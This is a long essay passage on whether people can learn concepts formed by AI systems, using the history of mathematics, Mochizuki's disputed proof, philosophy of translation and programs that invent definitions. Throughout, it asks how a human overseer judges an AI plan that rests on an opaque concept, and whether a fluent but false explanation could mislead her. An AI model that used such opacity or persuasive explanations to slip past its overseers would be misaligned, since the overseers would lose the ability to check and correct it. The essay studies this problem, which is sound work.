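Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published much of what is now linear algebra in 1844. He defined a product of two arrows that measures the area of the parallelogram they span, with a sign that flips when the order changes. For the arrows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the area is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. His readers had to get through a philosophical theory of "forms" before they reached anything this concrete. Möbius, who was as qualified as anyone to appreciate the book, declined to review it, and the publisher eventually pulped about 600 copies. A rewritten version in 1862 did little better. Hermann Hankel explained the ideas in an 1867 book, and Giuseppe Peano reduced part of them to a short list of axioms in 1888.

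From the 1890s, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi, of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, classified surfaces defined by polynomials, relying on a trained sense of how such surfaces behave "in general". They could follow one another's arguments, but outsiders could not tell the sound ones from the unsound ones, and in time the insiders couldn't either. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 double points, which are places where it pinches like the tip of a cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

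Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, tried to write out the Italian school's proofs in the 1930s, decided they needed new foundations, and began rebuilding the subject on algebra. André Weil published a different reconstruction in 1946. Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* quotes Zariski's doubt that their predecessors would "recognize in Weil's book their own familiar edifice". Alexander Grothendieck soon replaced Weil's language too, and the number theorist Brian Conrad, also quoted there, hopes nobody will ever have to read Weil's book again. Mathematicians kept the main results through these translations but mostly lost the Italians' way of seeing them.

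### Mochizuki's theory

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). He said they proved the abc conjecture, which concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c, as in 3 + 5 = 8, where d = 30, but occasionally it is smaller, as in 1 + 8 = 9, where d = 6. The conjecture is that for any ε > 0, only finitely many sums have c greater than d raised to the power 1 + ε.

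Almost nobody could follow Mochizuki's papers. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) argued that it was Mochizuki's responsibility to convince other mathematicians, and that there was no proof until he did. In 2015, many specialists met at a workshop in Oxford to digest the theory. Kiran Kedlaya remembers the workshop as enlightening but not a breakthrough, in one of the statements collected in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026).

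Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, and left convinced that it fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The argument involves several copies of the real number line, and comparing quantities on them requires matching the unit on one copy to the unit on another. Scholze and Stix found that following these matchings around a loop gives a different unit from the one at the start. Making the units agree requires a correction of order ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number chosen in the construction, and the resulting inequality is too weak to give the abc conjecture. Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, replied that they had expressed vague doubts without rigorous proofs. The papers appeared in his own institute's journal in 2021.

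Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. Mochizuki's proof averages over many versions of a certain structure, and Joshi holds that Mochizuki never established that more than one version exists. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix saw this problem but wrongly concluded that there cannot be many versions.

The most thorough outside examination is LANA, a project to verify the theory in Lean. Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, spent more than a year explaining IUT to the other members. He reports that many of them still feel "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. As of July 2026, the project was suspending judgement on whether the proof has a gap there or its members have not understood it deeply enough, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

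People disagree even about what LANA found. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, calls his opinion non-expert but reads the report as confirming a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix put it. A commenter replies with passages in which LANA rejects Scholze and Stix's specific argument. LANA says Mochizuki's inequality does not come from a comparison around that loop, so the mismatch alone does not refute him. LANA's reconstruction needs a different compatibility condition, which the members cannot prove but do not find obviously false. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes skeleton code for the disputed step.

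If the proof is wrong, IUT is not an example of a sound concept that people failed to grasp. But after fourteen years, specialists who have worked hard on it cannot say whether the proof is wrong or they have failed to understand it. An overseer in that position would not know whether to reject an AI's plan or keep studying it.

### What the successes had

Each of the successes gave people back results they already had. That can't be sufficient, though, because a definition can preserve every old theorem and still be useless to a reader. Venkatesh describes how William McCune, using a program called OTTER, proved that a single equation defines a group:

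x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

All the usual laws follow from it, and Venkatesh says that he could never use it in his course.

Small worked examples seem to matter more. Bombelli's readers could cube 2 + i themselves, whereas Grassmann's had to take a lot on trust first. Yet examples work best between people who already share a background. Venkatesh and his co-authors developed much of a theory of "hyperspherical varieties" from examples and expected properties before they had a definition. To explain the idea to outsiders, they wrote down five axioms, which Venkatesh finds less intuitive but much easier to communicate. The Italian geometers also had plenty of examples, but they lacked axioms that would explain their ideas to outsiders.

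A shared problem gives other people a reason to keep working through unfamiliar concepts. Mathematicians wanted to know which equations can be solved by a formula, so interest in Galois's papers survived a negative referee report. Grassmann's work didn't address a famous problem, so readers had less reason to persist with it. Mathematicians have spent years studying Mochizuki's theory because he claims it proves the abc conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but they still don't agree on whether it does.

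Independent derivations help people trust a result when they can't follow its author or don't take the author seriously. Kurt Heegner, another schoolteacher, solved a problem of Gauss's in 1952 using functions that had gone out of fashion. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, when others had reached the same result by different routes. Venkatesh writes that only then did they find his argument essentially valid. Galois theory, however, spread without anyone having to rediscover it independently.

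Galois's case also shows that the author doesn't have to be available if somebody like Liouville or Betti does the interpreting. But a willing interpreter is not always enough, as Hoshi's year with LANA suggests. Textbooks eventually let strangers learn a concept, but someone has to find the right form for it first. Grassmann wrote two books without finding it, and l'Hôpital's textbook taught a method whose foundations were still unsound.

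IUT has had nearly everything on this list, including a famous problem, long published papers and a patient interpreter. But outsiders lack a small case whose answer they know independently and can use to test their grasp of the disputed step. The theory yields results about ordinary numbers only through Corollary 3.12. I would not conclude much from a single example, and if the corollary is false no such test could succeed, but the lack of a test case is the clearest difference from Bombelli's equation, where the reader knew that the answer had to be 4.

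### Thurston on how understanding travels

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston explained why interpreters matter so much. In his view, mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of a community and only partly in its papers. Talking in person, with gestures and sketches, two specialists can exchange in minutes an idea that would take an hour to convey in a lecture and perhaps days to extract from an article. People also understand the same thing differently. Thurston listed several ways to think of a derivative, including as a ratio of infinitesimals, a slope, a speed and an epsilon-delta statement, and noted that reconciling them takes work.

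Thurston had learned this by getting it wrong. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. His papers assumed a background that few people shared, and within a few years most researchers had left the field, some of them warning students that Thurston was solving all its open problems. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he circulated lecture notes and spent much of his time teaching people how he thought. That field grew, and others proved theorems in it that he had not.

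In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) draw on Thurston to describe what a good proof gives readers beyond correctness, such as a sense of which steps matter most. They worry that an AI trained only for formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but leave this out.

### Kuhn's objection and Friedman's reply

Thomas Kuhn doubted that old results survive as special cases of new theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called rival frameworks *incommensurable*, a geometry term for lengths with no common measure. Scientists on either side of a revolution recognise different problems and standards, and they use the same words in different senses. Textbooks derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's for low speeds, but mass is conserved in Newton's theory and interchangeable with energy in Einstein's.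 Kuhn concluded that the derived theory only looks like Newton's.

Michael Friedman answered Kuhn in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). He agreed that each framework rests on principles that give its empirical claims their meaning, such as a geometry or a definition of simultaneity, and called these principles the *relativized a priori*. Scientists cannot test them in the ordinary way while relying on them, but do replace them in revolutions. (Landsman's *Rigour from rules* extends the idea to logic, treating rules of inference as practices that became norms and could still change.) According to Friedman, Kuhn missed that scientists can use the later framework to reconstruct the earlier one as an approximation and explain why it worked. For example, at the speed of an airliner, Einstein's formula for momentum differs from Newton's by less than one part in a trillion.

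An example from algebra suggests that such reconstructions can be incomplete. Venkatesh took a list of classical identities for the hypergeometric function, an infinite series that Euler and Gauss studied, and looked for natural derivations in two modern theories that include the function. Each theory explained some of the identities, but one identity had no natural place in either.

Another problem is that Friedman's reconstruction helps people who already have the new concepts make sense of the old ones, while an overseer has only the old ones. Friedman did address this, arguing that the new framework has to grow out of the old by steps that users of the old one can accept as reasonable. For relativity, these steps included decades of argument by Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré about the status of geometry, which Einstein could draw on. In his later work, Kuhn offered a different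 answer, that a historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did by immersion in their practice, without finding a modern word for it. So people may be able to learn a term even when they can't translate it.

### How far the argument from history reaches

The historical record overstates how often people caught up, because it comes largely from textbooks, and concepts that nobody could follow rarely get into textbooks. Heegner's proof and Wessel's picture were both nearly lost, and we know of them only because other people reached the same results. Nobody knows how many other ideas were lost. The record is therefore evidence that people can absorb some very strange concepts, but not that they absorb all of them.

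Everyone in these stories also had a human brain. Bombelli's successors could use Wessel's plane because they already knew how to rotate things. Venkatesh makes a similar point about number theorists, who often replace whole numbers with their remainders after division by a prime. Ordinary algebra, including division, still works on those remainders, so people can reuse what they learned at school. He compares his own solution to a competition problem with one found by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. Venkatesh worked with one prime at a time. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, so dividing one remainder by another can fail. In effect, it handled all the relevant primes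 at once. A trained number theorist can move between the two solutions without much difficulty. But Venkatesh thinks reasoning machines might lead to such a rewriting of mathematics that a mathematician of today and one of the near future could barely understand each other.

Then there is the time it took.

| Concept | Early account | Account that made it teachable | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
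| Complex numbers | Bombelli, 1572 | Gauss's plane, 1831 | 259 |
| Calculus with sound foundations | Leibniz, 1684 | Weierstrass's lectures, about 1860 | about 175 |
| Galois theory | Galois, about 1830 | Jordan, 1870 | about 40 |
| Grassmann's algebra | Grassmann, 1844 | Peano, 1888 | 44 |
| IUT | Mochizuki, 2012 | None by 2026 | 14 so far |

The choice of end points is debatable, but on any reasonable choice the older cases took longer than an overseer has. People have digested some recent results much faster. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, was explaining an AI-found result within days of its announcement. That result was a single explicit object that people could examine, so it is more like the picture frame than Galois's memoir.

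Past mathematicians also had little to absorb at once. Liouville had the papers of one man, Galois. The collection that OpenAI released in October 2026 contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Even at a month per paper, an expert would need sixty years to digest them all. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, expects many more results as significant as the Riemann hypothesis if progress continues at the past year's rate. Thurston alone proved far fewer theorems, and they were enough to make other mathematicians leave his field. Experts in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) expect the upheaval to particularly affect graduate students, who would otherwise become the next interpreters.

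Defenders of the argument from history can reply that AI can supply more explanations as well as more results. Poisson could have asked Galois a few questions at most. People can question an AI author without limit, and it can write a textbook for a single reader, starting from what she knows and adding examples where she gets stuck. This could shorten the delays and help with the volume. It doesn't address survivorship, and it helps with the difference between brains only if the AI can put the idea in a form that suits a human brain.

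Hoshi's experience is a warning here too, since more than a year of questions and answers did not get his colleagues past the point where they were stuck. An overseer must also learn from a textbook written by the system she is judging, and a fluent explanation may leave her feeling that she understands when she doesn't. Bombelli's readers had some protection against this because they knew the answer before he began. The official with the bed plan could look for the same protection by inventing two hospitals with five beds each, working out by hand which would run short, and only then asking the system for their slack-coupling.

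## Whether a concept could lie beyond human grasp

Every concept in the stories from Bombelli to Grothendieck began with a human, so at least one person could understand it. Nothing guarantees this for a concept that a machine forms. People might eventually understand all such concepts, as they came to understand complex numbers, or they might never understand some of them, however long they studied.

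Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien only if humans remain unable to grasp it and it affects what the machine computes. Uniform convergence is new to most students but not alien, because a teacher can explain it in an afternoon.

### What Explanatory Optimism claims

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans could understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour or, in its weak form, most of it. This would rule out concepts beyond human grasp wherever they matter to that behaviour, but the principle covers only systems "within some explanatory complexity class".

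The idea of a class comes from computer science, where a general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the physicist David Deutsch in suggesting that some minds may be similarly universal, able to understand any other mind in their class. They leave defining the classes to future work, and nobody has shown that humans and advanced AI systems belong to the same one. Until somebody does, the principle is hard to test. If an AI system baffled everyone for a century, a defender of the principle could say that the system belonged to a higher class, much as Lakatos's pupil could protect Euler's formula by counting only the solids that fit it as polyhedra.

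Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that researchers need the weak form of the principle to be true, because nobody could get far in studying the inner workings of neural networks if most of the concepts there were incomprehensible. This is a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also present an argument that successful neural networks contain real structure for researchers to find. It extends the philosopher Hilary Putnam's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They reason that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be just as miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. One network trained only to label pictures, for example, came to represent fur and car windows. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a human could grasp the structure inside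 a network. Fur and car windows are poor evidence for that because people already had those concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle requires only that people could learn a machine's concepts from the right explanation, even if those concepts differ from human ones. This is a weaker claim than that of some researchers, who expect all sufficiently capable systems to converge on the same concepts, which would leave little to translate. Evidence that machines think differently from people would therefore not refute the principle.

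### Davidson's argument from translation

Philosophers were arguing about untranslatable ways of thinking long before neural networks mattered. Kuhn's talk of scientists who "live in different worlds" was one of the targets of Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His case against wholly alien concepts runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a set of concepts goes with having a language, and speakers whose languages translate into each other can share their concepts.
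2. Wholly alien concepts would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours.
3. To count as expressing a rival set of concepts, the sentences of that language would have to be largely true.
4. We have no understanding of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation.
5. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Davidson takes it from the logician Alfred Tarski, who set a test for any theory of truth. A theory for German must yield results such as "*Schnee ist weiß* is true if and only if snow is white". Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, so nobody can apply the test to a language without translating it.

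Davidson also considers a way around this, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. The Saturnians could then tell us that the Plutonians have concepts we lack. Davidson asks how we would know the Saturnians were translating anything. We would have only their word, as we had translated it, and we might start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. An overseer who relied on one AI system to vouch for another's incomprehensible reasoning would be in a similar position.

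The argument is less secure for machines. AlphaZero has no language, but people can tell from its wins that it has learned something. A follower of Davidson could answer that, without language, it has skills but not concepts. That would settle how to use the word "concept", but the official would still have to decide whether to rely on the machine's skill. The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Tarski's test checks a theory of truth for a language we can translate, but it isn't obvious that a sentence must be translatable by us to be true.

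Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out less than an overseer would like. Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple term that no expression in another language matches. People can recognise such a gap because they can translate everything around it. Slack-coupling fits this description, as one opaque word in four pages of clear English. Davidson also argues that a partial failure of translation never forces us to say that someone's concepts differ from ours, since we could always say that their beliefs differ instead. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word differently. But the official would still not understand the word if she called her difficulty a difference of belief. Davidson does not conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts, because he thinks that if we cannot make sense of saying that sets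 of concepts differ, we cannot make sense of saying that they are the same.

### Anything a program computes has a definition

A simpler argument against alien concepts applies to machines in particular. A concept can influence what an AI system does only through the system's computation, which consists of a finite number of steps, mostly additions and multiplications. People understand these operations, so a patient person could write out exactly what the concept amounts to, using only ideas people already have.

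Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about what they call the "straightforward explanation" of a network. Anyone can record each step the network takes from a given input to its output, and the record is a formal proof that the network produces that output. A list of the weights and the rules for combining them would cover every other input too.

This argument seems sound, and unlike Davidson's it doesn't depend on a theory of truth. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that such explanations are usually neither concise nor illuminating. The official's appendix contains a complete formula for slack-coupling, but it hasn't helped her understand the concept.

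### Minds with limits

The best-known argument for the opposite view comes from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs it. Nagel asks us to think of people who never pass the mental age of nine, and so will never understand many mathematical truths. He then imagines beings as far above us intellectually as we are above those people. It seems natural to think that these beings could understand truths that we never will.

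Nagel's opponents reply that we can't make sense of this suggestion. In their view, general words such as "exists" or "true" reach no further than our more specific ideas of what can exist or be true. But people with a permanent mental age of nine could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that there is no more to mathematics than they can follow.

Edward is nevertheless unconvinced by Nagel, who explains why his view is intuitive but doesn't answer Davidson's reasons for rejecting it. Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. The child still doesn't see it, and in Edward's story will only ever be able to see it in simple positions. Yet the child already has every idea used in the explanation, such as king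 and move. So even if Davidson is right that we can translate every truth into our language, Nagel could still be right that we can't understand some of them.

But the child could get further with a pencil. If the losing side has five legal replies after each of the opponent's first three moves, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 lines of play. The child could tick them off one at a time and confirm that each ends in checkmate. She would know that the player was right to resign, but she might have no idea what made the position lost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people time, memory devices and other aids, so whether this child counts against their principle depends on whether ticking off 125 lines amounts to understanding.

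McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* gives a more general account of mental limits. McGinn calls a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could see water boil and wonder why, but it could never explain it, because it couldn't form the idea of an invisible molecule. Physics would always be a mystery to this mind, but only because of the limits on the ideas it can form.

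McGinn argues that the human mind cannot grasp how the brain produces consciousness. He admits that our long failure to explain it suggests this but doesn't prove it. He also recounts that John Locke believed in the seventeenth century that people could never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of it came from perception. People later developed atomic theory. Locke had mistaken the limits of the concepts available to him for the limits of the human mind, and anyone who declares a machine's concept unlearnable could make the same mistake.

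Comparisons with animals are also weaker than they look, because humans can write down a calculation they can't hold in their heads and learn algebra from a book, while a monkey can't. These abilities are much of the reason for optimism about human understanding, but they don't remove every limit. Edward's child can also read and write, and there are still concepts the child can't grasp.

### Why a machine's concepts might drift away from ours

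None of this shows that AI systems would form concepts of the difficult kind. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes three pressures that could push them towards unfamiliar ones:

- **Choice.** There may be many good ways to classify the world, and human categories reflect human needs and brains.
- **Usefulness.** Other concepts may suit a task better, so a system that people train to predict accurately will tend to find them.
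- **Truth.** The world may be very unlike the human picture of it, so a more accurate model would look stranger.

A new concept takes computing power to invent, which sometimes counts against inventing one. Using the concept also takes more power if it is needlessly detailed, as quantum mechanics would be for calculating the path of a cannonball. But a good concept can save work, and the essay predicts that computing demands will matter less as systems become more capable.

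The essay also discusses concepts invented for a particular activity. No one would have had the idea of a pawn without first having the idea of a game like chess. An AI system that takes on tasks no human has attempted will likely coin many such concepts, and slack-coupling could be one. People may lack these concepts only because they have never needed them.

However, the essay uses "alien" to mean unlike ours, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to mean untranslatable. The people listening to the essay's physicist in the year 500 lacked her concepts, but their descendants learned electronics. So the three pressures support premise 1 of the drift argument, that capable systems will rely on concepts humans lack. They give much less reason to think that humans could never learn those concepts.

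### Stating, using and grasping a concept

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating several things a person can do with a concept. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) raise part of this objection against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. McGinn's evidence is that people find the link between brain and mind baffling. This might show that they could never intuitively understand the true theory, but not that they could never find it, write it down and confirm it.

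For oversight, it helps to distinguish between stating, using and grasping a concept. *Stating* a concept means defining it in terms other people already have. *Using* it means applying it to new cases and getting the right results. *Grasping* it means seeing why it works, well enough to tell where it would stop working.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. The official can state and use slack-coupling but can't grasp it. Euler was in a somewhat similar position with √−1, which he used with great skill while calling it impossible. A chess master uses many ideas that she could not define. Someone who printed out all of AlphaZero's weights would have stated its idea of a good move in full, but could not use the printout to choose a move during a game.

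Vlerick and Boudry point out that a person can also grasp a false theory. Someone can perfectly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth. This should worry an overseer more than bafflement. If the system told the official that slack-coupling is just the share of beds that two hospitals both count as spare, she might understand this easily and sign the plan. If the explanation were wrong, her feeling of understanding would not reveal it.

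Any concept that works through a program's computation has a definition, so people can state it, at least in principle. If some of these concepts are alien, it must be because nobody can grasp them.

### How definitions grow

Some simple arithmetic shows why it is little comfort that people can state every concept. Suppose that the definition of a term uses five other terms, that each of those has a definition with five terms of its own, and so on for ten levels, until every term is one the reader knows. If no term appears twice, the full definition contains

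5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

basic terms. Someone who read one term per second for eight hours a day would need 339 days to get through it. By the end she would have forgotten the beginning, and at no point would she have met an idea she didn't already have.

Naming the terms in between helps in two ways. A reader who already grasps the five terms just below the top needs to think about only those five. And if the same terms recur, she has to learn each only once. Suppose each level below the top has just five different terms, and every definition uses all five terms from the level below. The full expansion is still 9,765,625 terms long, but the reader has only 46 definitions to learn, one for the top term and five for each of the nine levels below it. If no terms recurred, she would have to learn 2,441,406 definitions, so naming the terms would not be enough on its own.

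The length of a concept's definition in basic terms is a poor guide to how hard the concept is for someone who learns it another way. Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, defined the number 1 within a formal theory of sets. The logician Adrian Mathias calculated in 2002 that this definition, written out in full, is more than four and a half trillion symbols long, yet small children grasp the number 1.

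Mathematicians found those routes through centuries of work on their definitions. A record of a network's arithmetic has no named intermediate steps, so a person or another program has to find them. A poor choice of steps could leave the reader with millions of definitions where 46 would have been enough.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that explanations need to be short, and suggest that their length should grow more slowly than the number of weights in the network. An explanation could meet this condition and still be too long for anyone to read. If its length in words were the square root of the number of weights, an explanation of a network with a trillion weights would have a million words, which a person could read in about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. If its length were the number of weights raised to the power 0.9, which also meets the condition, it would have about 63 billion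 words and take about 480 years to read without sleep.

### The question that remains

Whether any concept is permanently beyond human grasp is an open question. An overseer doesn't have to settle it, because she can't tell before her deadline whether she could never grasp a concept or would need ten years to learn it. LANA's members are still stuck after more than a year of instruction, and they can't yet tell either. The difference does matter to whoever decides how much to spend on better explanations, since no amount of money would clarify a concept that humans can never grasp.

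The overseer needs to know how long it would take her to learn the concept, compared with how long she has. If slack-coupling rests on the 46 definitions described above and each takes her an hour, she could learn them in about six working days. That would be soon enough if the plan were due in two weeks, but not if it were due tomorrow. If hospitals used the same measure for the next twenty years, it would be well worth spending six days to learn it.

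However, the system may not keep using the same measure. Suppose it revises its plans every week and introduces 60 new definitions each time, while the official can learn only 40 in a full week of work. After a year she would be 1,040 definitions behind, even though she was capable of understanding every one of them. Explanatory Optimism is a claim only about what people can understand "given sufficient time", so even its strong form could be true while she fell further behind every week.

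## Programs that invent definitions

The system that left an official 1,040 definitions behind in a year was imaginary, but real programs have been inventing mathematical definitions since the 1970s. Most of what they produced was easy to read, though people often had to work out why it mattered.

### AM and HR

Douglas Lenat's program AM, finished in 1976, started with concepts about sets and lists and some 250 rules of thumb for forming new concepts and choosing which to pursue. It appeared to rediscover elementary number theory. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how it did so:

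1. Lenat supplied a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they have the same length.
2. A rule called CANONIZE looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same length into equal lists. It replaced every element with the token T, so that any list of three things became T, T, T.
3. AM defined addition and multiplication on these lists of T's. It then noticed that some factorisations are pairs, and arrived at the prime numbers.
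4. It restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Critics asked how much of this Lenat had put in himself. Haase points to the second step, where AM had only a class of lists with identical elements. Lenat himself named the class "Numbers", which connected it with everything people know about numbers. CANONIZE never worked again, because it could recognise only a few ways of varying a list and could do nothing with the concept it had just made. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blame AM's failure to find new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up, but they too ask "where the meaning really resides" in such a program's concepts. Many of AM's other inventions were useless, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and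 put the answer, true or false, into a set.

Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, came closer to inventing something new. It used a small set of rules to combine a few tables about the whole numbers up to 100. Its first attempt at number theory produced the sequence 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and so on. Colton looked at HR's definition only after he failed to find the sequence in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He expected something complicated, but the definition was simple. A number belongs if it is divisible by its number of divisors. For example, 12 belongs because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6.

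Colton called these numbers *refactorable* and published them in February 1999 as a machine invention. In March, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him that they had defined the same numbers in 1990. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* gives Kennedy and Cooper's name for them, tau numbers. Lenat had similarly thought for a while that AM had invented a class of numbers that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied decades earlier.

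HR's concepts were readable because Colton built the program with few tables and rules, which kept its definitions short, and because each definition came with a list of examples. Some definitions were oddly phrased. HR defined an even number, for instance, as any n for which some m satisfies m + m = n, but a reader can work that out in seconds. Readable definitions also let people check HR's claims. It conjectured, in effect, that if a refactorable number is a perfect square, then one less than its count of divisors never divides it. Colton believed this until he found that 36,360,900, which is 6,030 squared, has 135 divisors and is divisible by both 135 and 134.

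People still did most of the work. Colton proved the theorems about refactorable numbers himself, and MathWorld credits Zelinsky with proving in 2002 that no three consecutive numbers are all refactorable. People also selected the sequences. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* that the encyclopedia accepted seventeen of HR's sequences, but HR produced many others that seemed of no great interest.

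HR is a small exception to premise 2 of the drift argument, since its design kept its concepts understandable to humans. But the same design limited it to concepts that a few rules could express.

### A replay of the polyhedron story

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues gave a program a task based on the history of Euler's formula. The program had to relate V − E + F to the Betti numbers R₀, R₁ and R₂ without being given either.

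The data came from surfaces cut into triangles. In the simplest version, the surfaces were spheres and ring doughnuts. For each surface, one table records which corners each edge joins, and another records which edges bound each triangle. The program received the height, width, rank and nullity of each table. The rank is the number of independent columns, and the nullity is the width minus the rank. The heights and widths are V, E and F, and the Betti numbers are differences between the quantities supplied. For example, R₁ is the nullity of the edge table minus the rank of the triangle table. A tetrahedron has six edges and both its tables have rank 3, so R₁ is (6 − 3) − 3 = 0, as it should be for a surface without a hole.

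Two agents with opposing goals learn by trial and error. The *conjecturing agent* steers a program that fits formulas to the data and combines them into statements. It gets its largest reward when an automated prover in Lean proves a statement that also passes some simple checks that it isn't trivial, and a small reward for longer statements. The *sceptical agent* loses when the conjecturing agent wins, and controls how much weight each surface gets in the fitting. It can therefore introduce doughnuts after the conjecturing agent has found a pattern among spheres, much as the picture frame was introduced after Euler's formula.

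Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for spheres and doughnuts:

| Version | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using R₁ | Proved statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise in the proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
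| Formula-fitting alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding proofs barely changed how often V − E + F appeared, but it made R₁ appear much more often. This fits the history, in which Euler spotted V − E + F in a table of counts, whereas Betti numbers came from efforts to explain and prove the formula.

The full system also met the benchmark. One of its statements, translated into the usual notation, is that if V − E + F = R₂, then R₀ = R₁. This follows from Poincaré's formula, V − E + F = R₀ − R₁ + R₂. Other statements were less impressive. One that the prover accepted has V − E + F = 2 in its conclusion, but its conditions require R₁ to be both 0 and 2. No surface can meet those conditions, so the statement is vacuously true.

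As with AM, people supplied much of the meaning. Aggarwal and colleagues chose ranks and nullities as the starting quantities, so each Betti number could be calculated with at most one subtraction, and they recognised the right combination when it appeared. They acknowledge that seeing that this algebra describes shape was itself a breakthrough, which their experiment cannot entirely control for. But the starting quantities were not enough by themselves, since formula-fitting alone produced 750 statements without using either idea.

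They also gave commercial language models the numbers for spheres and doughnuts, in unlabelled columns, and asked for an interesting formula. A run succeeded if the model recognised the mathematics of Betti numbers, which was in all the models' training data. With mild hints, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 12 of 60 runs, and the other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, never succeeded. When the prompt suggested looking for "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten runs and Astra in one.

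Astra's failures are interesting because its formulas could be correct. In one run it described every row using a whole number t and a sign s that is either 1 or −1. In its formula E = 3t, F = 2t and V = t + s + 1, which gives

V − E + F = (t + s + 1) − 3t + 2t = s + 1

So s is the Euler characteristic minus one, and it distinguishes spheres from doughnuts. Astra had found the distinction that matters and stated it exactly, but it described the rows as lying on "two parallel affine lines" and did not mention shape. Someone who knows topology can translate this quickly, but anyone else would have a correct formula without knowing what it was about, like the official with slack-coupling.

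These results don't show that the small system is better at forming concepts than the language models. It was trained on the task and its operators suited the answer, whereas the models were given one prompt and weren't told what the researchers would find interesting.

### Definitions revised without human referees

The prover in that system won't accept a false theorem, but most concepts that matter to oversight have no comparable check. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested what happens when language models revise everyday definitions on their own. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including "game", "friend" and "to lie". One model instance proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. Three models from different companies took turns in 120 chains of 50 rounds each, for a total of 6,000 rounds.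 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for another 1,200 rounds.

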